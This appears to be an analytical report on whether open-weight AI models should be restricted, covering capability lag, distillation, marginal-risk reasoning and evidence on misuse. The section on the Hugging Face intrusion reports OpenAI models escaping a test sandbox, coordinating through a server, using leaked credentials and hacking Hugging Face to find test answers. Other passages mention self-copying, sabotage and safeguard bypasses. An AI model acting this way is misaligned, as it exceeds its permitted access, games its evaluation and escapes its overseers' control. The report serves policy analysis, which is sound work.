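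One of the networks represents a small company with antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as released, and K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests.

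With so few attempts, models called "comparable" could still differ considerably, with either one ahead. The estimated lag also depends on the choice of Mythos 5 for the comparison. Epoch AI describes it as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests, and if Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new networks, the lag would be about seven months. Even so, an open-weight model had roughly reached the level of the spring's jump by November, much sooner than if open models had only continued along the old trend.

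According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. The model still did well on AISI's networks, and it might do better if someone restored that ability by fine-tuning.

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. On AISI's hacking tests, it fell between 2025 and July 2026 and has changed little since. On Epoch AI's general index, it rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would disappear on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best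 open-weight model's lag was 93 days.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models' lag behind closed ones grows and shrinks in cycles. A closed developer makes a breakthrough, such as the first reasoning model, and pulls ahead. Others then work out how it was done and close the gap. By their measurements, open models took about half as long to match the first closed model of each new era as in the era before. But they divide the history of language models into only three eras, too few to establish that the halving will continue, and they acknowledge that choosing the leading models is partly subjective.

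### Distillation

The most disputed explanation for the short lag is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. It can work with very little data. For example, training on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model doubled Qwen2.5's score in a mathematics competition.

In late July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale. He described this as theft of American technology, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes both statements but no reply from Moonshot. According to The Decoder, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

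The dates limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Fable 5 was available for three days in June before the export control directive, and again from 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about 18 days of access. That is enough time to collect answers for a late round of fine-tuning, but too little to account for K3's pretraining. Moonshot could have copied from older Claude models for much longer.

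Anthropic had made an earlier and more specific accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's would total about 7 billion, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which it trained Kimi K2. Examples from a strong model can have far more effect than their number suggests, so how much they helped can't be judged from their small share.

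There is less evidence for the accusations against Z.ai. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Resemblance between models is weak evidence of distillation, because the web now contains so much chatbot output that a model can come to resemble another through ordinary training data.

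Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His claim is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. According to Uren, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect and that changes in how developers train models are making it less important. Neither denies that distillation happens. Only Moonshot could measure its contribution directly, by training K3 again without the disputed data.

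The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that copied Claude's answers would get plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. K3 had this combination of strengths and weaknesses, but it would also have had it if Moonshot had spent less effort on training it to hack. K3.1 Pro's results in December make distillation a less complete explanation, because Moonshot's models caught up with Mythos 5 while the filters were still in place.

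Closed developers have tried several defences against copying. Their terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. In 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, and OpenAI began asking some customers for identity documents before giving them access to its most advanced models. OpenAI also shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, which gives copiers less to learn from. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. These are hard to detect because 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, about what a busy programmer might send.

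Another defence changes the model's answers. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University adjusted how a model chooses its words so that another model trained on its reasoning would learn less. Stronger adjustments also made the original model less accurate, so paying customers would get worse answers.

If distillation explains much of the lag, these defences could lengthen it. The Decoder's point about filters suggests they could also protect particular skills. A developer that limits a model to vetted users leaves little for others to copy. But a follower needs only one good set of answers, which it can reuse or sell, and every measure that makes copying harder also inconveniences honest customers.

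### Methods, people and computing power

Much of what a developer needs is public. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published a new training method called Muon in late 2024. Moonshot adapted it for large models and reported in February 2025 that it needed only about half the usual computing power. Moonshot then used a version of it to train Kimi K2. K2's design also closely resembles that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had described in detail. Closed developers mostly keep their own methods secret, but open-weight developers can still learn from each other.

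Releasing a product shows competitors that the method behind it works, even if the developer keeps the method secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 with a paper describing how to get similar results by rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

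Researchers also carry knowledge with them. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked with Google researchers on an influential language model before starting the company. Companies can guard particular secrets more carefully, but they can do little to stop researchers from using their general experience elsewhere. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Open and closed developers also build and train their models with much of the same free software, such as PyTorch.

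Followers also need less computing power to reach a given level of capability than the developer that reached it first. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, from August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, and came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

General efficiency gains probably explain only a small part of that difference. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 1.7 over the six months between the two models, whereas the estimated difference is a factor of 11. The rest could come from distillation, Moonshot's own research, or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch labels speculative. Restricting a follower's access to chips could lengthen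 the lag, but this is less effective against a developer that can make do with a tenth of the computing power.

Independent research would be the hardest cause to counter. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the stages after pretraining. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro also differs from K3 mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program can check whether the model's code runs or its exploit works, without help from a stronger model. This supports Lambert's view but doesn't rule out distillation, since post-training can also include another model's answers.

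To the extent that open-weight developers make their own advances, defences against copying will not slow them down, and they will not necessarily stay behind closed developers. A developer that depends on copying has to wait for a closed model to appear, but one that can train a model by trial and error could reach a dangerous capability first. Defenders would then not have seen the capability in a closed model beforehand.

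## How much harm open release adds

The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that publishing the most capable models causes serious harm that would not otherwise occur. Releasing a dangerous model may add little danger, because criminals already have search engines, older models and ways around the safeguards of closed models. Open models have already added serious harm through sexual abuse imagery. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the evidence is mainly tests and forecasts.

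### What to compare a release with

Marginal risk compares the expected harm over the same period with and without a release:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The baseline is the expected harm without the release. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without the release, so anyone making the estimate has to assume what attackers would have had anyway. In the invented example below, a new open-weight model would bring the yearly chance of a serious attack to 2.0%.

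| What the baseline includes | Yearly chance without the release | Increase from the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| The above, plus closed models that people misuse despite their safeguards | 1.4% | 0.6 points |
| The above, plus earlier open-weight models | 1.8% | 0.2 points |

Another developer might release a similar model anyway. If a rival would do so three months later, the release adds risk only during those three months, which raises the year's risk by about 0.05 points. Releasing the same model can add between 0.05 and 1 point, depending on the baseline.

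For a decision about a single release, the baseline should in principle include everything attackers would still have if the model were withheld. But some of this is hard to estimate. For example, how much closed models help attackers depends on how well their safeguards work. If almost anyone can trick a closed model into helping, an equally capable open one adds little risk. When closed developers improve their filters, the marginal risk of the open model goes up, even though the open model has not changed.

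If developers discount the harm that rivals would cause anyway, they can all justify releasing dangerous models. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each expects the other to publish. Each concludes that its own release adds no harm, so both publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. It also recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

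A second model with the same abilities as the first can add more harm than its developer expects. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers may not know about the first model, may find the second easier to use, or may combine the two if their strengths differ. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, also become more common as more people use unsafe models.

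### The framework of 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is largely why marginal risk became central to this debate. Its 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open release. They objected that studies often showed an open model producing dangerous information without checking whether the same information was already on the web.

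The framework has six steps. The analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The second and third steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The fourth is to estimate how much harm open models add. The last two are to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added harm, and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For example, a spam filter may catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes good phishing emails doesn't necessarily cause many more successful scams.

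Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They added that the six were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient to show an increase in risk. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

The framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers, and the group left out AI takeover scenarios. The low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them. The group said the rating applied to the models of early 2024, which were far weaker at hacking than the open models of late 2026.

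### Small increases that add up

Suppose ten developers release open-weight models one after another, and each model raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Each developer follows a rule against adding more than 0.5 points to a baseline that includes earlier releases.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Total increase since the start | Passes if the baseline moves | Passes if the baseline is fixed |
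|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | Yes | No |
| Tenth | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | Yes | No |

Each of the ten releases passes on its own, but together they add 2 percentage points of annual risk, four times the limit. If that increase lasted for a decade, it would create an 18% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.98^10).

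The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open-weight models, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each release against the developer's previous one. The essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can get any increase past a limit by splitting it into smaller steps, and that the total rises faster when more companies take such steps.

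The best reply is that the marginal figure is still the right one for a decision about a single model. When nine models are already public, blocking the tenth prevents an increase of 0.2 points, not the 2.0 points attributed to all ten. The combined increase may also be less than 2.0 points. If all ten models give attackers the same help, the first accounts for most of the harm, and better defences may offset some of the rest.

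A reader of the essay illustrated this with a hypothetical case in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Any such AI has a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome. The risk of extinction is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Each developer adds less risk than the one before, as predicted in the reply. But a limit on the risk each developer may add would let the third go ahead because it adds less than three points, even though the risk from the first two is already 86.4%.

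The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as a world without modern AI that has only the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts this with a baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and warns about a shift towards the latter. It found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommends that developers make this clear, without requiring either one. Two studies from 2025 show how to work with a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses historical rates and expert advice to estimate how often a harm would occur without language models, and then estimates the increase from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for attacks such as ransomware against small companies, so its results are estimates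 of harm rather than counts of attacks.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. It would block the third developer in the example because of a total that the first two had mostly created, which rewards whoever releases first. Once the total exceeded the limit, it would also block a model that added nothing. A sensible regulator would therefore use the total to decide whether society can accept any further increase, and the marginal figure to decide what blocking a particular release would achieve. If the total is already too high, blocking new releases can't bring it down, because nobody can withdraw the old ones.

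In practice, the industry mostly uses moving baselines. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards had to stay stronger than the rival's. Microsoft's framework explicitly counted open-weight models as part of the baseline. An open release could therefore lead closed developers to protect their own models less, and any resulting harm should count towards the release's marginal risk.

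Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can compound, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. But they recommend the lightest checks for open models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier advances, a model that would once have needed an outside audit could qualify for a simple evaluation, even if society is no better at coping with it.

### Sexual abuse imagery

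People made fake sexual images long before open-weight models existed, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. Kapoor and colleagues mention a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open image models made the abuse easier to personalise and repeat. One person can fine-tune a model on photographs of a classmate or a celebrity and share it, and others can use it to make new images of the victim without any technical skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or even a phone.

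The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has published some of the best figures. In one month of 2023, it found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and concluded that 2,978 broke British law. The charity found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

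These counts don't identify the model behind each image, and they depend partly on where the analysts looked. But according to Casper, the foundation also found that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline, where no company can moderate or detect what people make. In 2025 the foundation reported that some of the most realistic videos appeared to come from a freely available model that offenders had fine-tuned on real abuse footage.

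Closed models can cause the same kind of harm. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry and pressure from several governments, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on offenders' computers.

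This is the clearest support for the fourth premise. Even so, some new image models may add little harm, because offenders already have older ones that work well for still pictures. The surge in videos suggests that a release can still add a lot of harm when the model can do something older ones could not. Language models raise different questions, because most of the harm people fear from them has not happened.

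### Cyberattacks

The evidence that open-weight models could help attackers is now strong. UK AISI and CAISI found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself. But there are few documented attacks in which an open model played a part, and those show little added harm.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware emailed to government officials. It sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model wrote in reply, which collected information about the infected computer and copied documents. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Such a group could easily have written the commands itself. It also used a copy of the model hosted on Hugging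 Face, which could have blocked its requests.

Criminals also switch between open and closed models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other ran on Grok, a closed model, with instructions that bypassed its safeguards. If the two were equally useful to customers, the open model added little harm.

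One of the most serious documented cases of misuse involved a closed model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had pretended to be doing defensive security work. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had been running a private copy of an equally capable open model, it could have continued without any developer noticing. The marginal risk of open release in such a case is the loss of the developer's ability to detect and interrupt the campaign.

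The public record may be misleading because attacks that use a private copy of a model are harder to trace. Anthropic can see how customers use Claude, but investigators of these attacks usually see only the results, such as a stolen password or a piece of malware. If they identified the model in one of every 50 such attacks, the chance of a year with no identified case would be about 55% with 30 attacks a year and 5% with 150. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against thousands of serious attacks a year but weak evidence against dozens, and it is not evidence that any are happening.

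### Biological weapons

No open-weight model is publicly known to have helped someone carry out a biological attack. Researchers have instead tested whether AI helps beginners with related but harmless work. Two large trials from 2026 had sharply different results. They used mostly closed models from mid-2025, which the best open models have since caught up with on many tests.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no biology experience on difficult questions and computer-based tasks. Some could use several AI models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had results from experts without AI for four of the tests, and the novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three. The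 models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly split 153 novices into two groups, each with eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Both groups could search the web, and one could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety filters. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the group without it.

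The AI group did better on some intermediate measures. About 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

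The two trials are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is much easier than making the experiment work. Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant to an actual weapon, and it is evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into capable virologists. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also tested only beginners working alone, not trained biologists or groups, and the models are now more than a year old.

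Neither trial compared an open model with a closed one, but nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. If people with bad intentions found it equally easy, publishing the weights of a similar model in 2025 would have added little harm. Several developers of closed models have since introduced stronger filters for dangerous biology, so open release probably adds more harm now.

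Independent researchers who evaluated the safety of Kimi K2.5 in 2026 found that its dual-use abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons. Anyone with the weights could also remove its remaining refusals. This suggests that releasing K2.5 made help with such requests easier to get, but it doesn't show that the help would be enough to make a weapon. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss didn't address that question either.

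In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to estimate how many people would die if developers openly released models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Writing shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, he expected about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a very deadly pandemic.

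Greenblatt estimated that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and thought open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. An increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic, would bring that to 100,000. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would be that large.

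Even so, he did not think that people who worry most about AI takeover should campaign against these releases. He put the chance of a takeover at about 30% and thought open weights probably reduced that risk by enough to outweigh the deaths. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and modify strong models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. But he would not campaign for release either, because he considered the benefit uncertain and called the deaths "a large tax in blood".

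Greenblatt's estimate assumes that closed models have good safeguards and depends heavily on how many competent terrorists would try. One reader objected that terrorists have long had cheap ways to kill many people and have seldom used them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists but said a handful of attempts would be enough for the low probabilities he had in mind. Another reader pointed out that safety researchers mostly used small open models, not the largest ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit without publishing the most dangerous weights.

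The absence of such a pandemic doesn't test Greenblatt's figure. If open models added 0.33 percentage points to the yearly risk, there would still be a 99% chance of them causing no pandemic in three years. Evidence has to come from better trials, including some with trained people and current open models, and from records of what would-be attackers have tried.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators don't share and they can no longer stop it. Some people expect open release to make this more likely, because there will be many more operators and some will take no precautions. In 2023 an anonymous programmer told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but someone could give the same instruction to a capable open-weight model, and the model's developer would be unable to shut it down.

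The number of models matters for loss of control, though it may not for misuse. A terrorist who already has one suitable model may gain little from a second, but a second uncontrolled system is another chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. Two such models could nearly double the risk, and they might also help each other. The second model would add less risk if it shared the first one's flaw, as models built with similar methods might.

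Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release increases this risk compared with closed release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai, which publishes open weights, helped write their framework and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim about the evidence is fair. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found a worrying ability to sabotage tasks and some tendency to copy itself, but no sign of long-term malicious goals. The evaluation did not show that publishing the weights made the model harder to control than selling access to it.

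Historical rates of harm can't show how much open release adds to the risk of losing control of a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that its usual baseline, the harm that would occur without language models, doesn't exist for loss of control. Researchers can compare the conditions under which people run open and closed models, such as whether anyone monitors them and who can switch them off. This would show how much protection open release removes, but not how often that protection would be needed.

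The disagreement is partly about different generations of models. Greenblatt thought open release probably reduced the risk of takeover at the capability level he was discussing. He expected it to increase the risk once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or could copy themselves, obtain resources and adapt without human help. With a lag of only a few months, open models could reach that level soon after closed ones, possibly before Tse and colleagues have the evidence they are waiting for.

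## What restricting release would cost

The fifth premise of the argument for restriction is that the harm from release outweighs the benefits lost by restricting it. The size of that loss depends on what people could use instead. Withholding the most capable weights would take away little if a slightly older open model met people's needs, or if developers gave vetted users access to a closed model.

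The software industry argued for openness in two public appeals in 2026. Microsoft organised the first, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they consider a ban the wrong response. They want policymakers to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

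The second appeal came in December from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for business software companies. It urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it said benefit many industries, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The BSA does not oppose every restriction. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, it had recommended "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that threaten national security.

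### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights often cite an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, broke in while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and disconnected the test environment from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models worked as many separate agents, which could install software through an internal server called Artifactory and also used it to leave messages for one another. From 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get online.

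The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July.

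To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. It first tried using AI agents built on leading closed models to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials involved. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face later complained in a post that the models' safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one" (quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, 2026).

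Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach as well as respond to it, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in connection with the later analysis. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack.

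The case does not show that defenders need open weights at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was at least four months behind the best closed models at hacking. Vetted access could have prevented the refusals. OpenAI (2026) reports that it added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but only after the attack. A company would have to arrange such access before it needed help, and a small firm might not qualify. Hugging Face would also still have sent the log to an outside provider. It could even have sent it to OpenAI, without knowing that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack.

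A small firm may struggle to run a large open model too. One reader of the disclosure asked what a victim without an expensive server could do, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2.

### Whether openness favours defenders

The signatories of the industry letter argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) adds that a subscription costing $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices. Stout thinks local open models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing, review logs and check for infections on that scale.

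Small models are mostly enough for those routine tasks, and restricting only the most capable models would leave them available. Stronger models matter more for finding new flaws before attackers do, because they may catch some that weaker models miss. But how strong a model defenders need depends partly on what attackers have. Publishing a stronger model gives it to both sides. Withholding it keeps it from attackers who rely on open weights, but doesn't stop a state from using its own model or a criminal from tricking a closed one.

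GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse to work with attack code, which also makes it useful to criminals. Replying to the letter on Anthropic's behalf, Amodei disputes the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. His main example is biology, where an attacker with a capable model might need only widely available materials, while defences take years to build. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, so the case for giving defenders open models is much stronger for software than for biology.

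### Research that needs the weights

According to Brookings, anyone can scrutinise an open system, but only the developer's staff can examine the inner workings of a closed one. The industry letter compares this to open-source software, where many programmers read the code and find mistakes in it. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can so far interpret only a little of what a model's weights do.

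Outside researchers have learned a lot from open weights. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) mentions evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) but gives no examples. Arditi and colleagues, for example, had to look inside 13 models and change their calculations to discover that refusal depends largely on one internal feature. Tests of tamper resistance also require weights that researchers can modify.

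Much of this research used small models and could continue if developers stopped publishing their strongest ones. The exception is research on properties that change with scale. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues needed models with up to 405 billion weights to show that removing safeguards matters more in larger models.

Developers could give the weights of the most capable models to approved researchers, but the weights might leak, as those of Meta's first Llama did. Letting researchers run experiments on the developer's servers would be safer, but the developer would then decide who could study its product and which experiments they could run. A public body could make those decisions instead.

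### Privacy and local control

Some organisations cannot easily send their data to an AI company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for professional uses including sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing. According to Brookings, a model on a local device also keeps working when the connection fails and avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server, which could matter for a search-and-rescue drone.

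Most of these uses would still be possible if the largest models were restricted. A drone can't carry the hardware needed to run Kimi K3, and a hospital can summarise its records with a weaker model. An organisation that needs both privacy and frontier capability would lose more. A closed developer could install its model in sealed hardware on such an organisation's premises, so that the data stayed there and the customer couldn't copy the weights.

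With sealed hardware, the developer could still change the terms or end the contract, so customers would not have permanent control. A government can also interrupt the service, as the June order against Anthropic did, but such an order could not have disabled a private copy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if the weights are open. If AI becomes central to the economy, he writes, this could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Weaker open models would preserve some of that independence, but vetted access would not, because whoever grants it can revoke it.

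### Price and competition

Open weights are usually free to download, but AI providers still have to pay for the computing to run them. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that this cost rises with use, whichever model a provider runs. Open weights lower prices because any cloud company can offer the same model, so it is hard for one company to charge much more than its computing costs. Closed developers also have to compete with that price.

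The industry letter recommends using the strongest models only for the hardest problems. Suppose a company has 100,000 tasks a month, each costing $1 with a frontier model or $0.10 with an older open one. Using the frontier model for everything costs $100,000. If the older model can handle 90% of the tasks, the bill falls to $19,000 ($10,000 for the hard tasks and $9,000 for the rest). A ban on publishing new frontier-level weights would not immediately affect this saving.

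In the longer term, a fixed limit on capability would do more harm than a delay. If developers had to wait six months before publishing a model, open models would keep improving but would trail closed ones by a little more than they do now. Under a fixed limit, closed models would pull further ahead every year. Nathan Lambert warned in his newsletter Interconnects in July 2026 that the freedom to customise open models may stop mattering if closed ones get too far ahead.

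### Countries that cannot train their own models

Most governments and universities will never be able to afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that they will adapt open models to their own languages, laws and public services. Many already use Chinese ones, which accounted for 41% of model downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

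The June order applied even to citizens of countries friendly to the United States, which shows why a government might prefer a model it can keep. Vetted access would still leave that government dependent on the developer's government, which can always change the list of approved users.

Open weights reduce a country's dependence on foreign AI developers but don't end it. The country still needs chips and electricity to run a large model, and it relies on a foreign developer for the next version. Uren noted in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on open-weight models. If the supply stopped, existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models. An older model may be good enough for translation or tax advice for years, but it may not be good enough for defence against a state with the newest models.

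### Concentration of power

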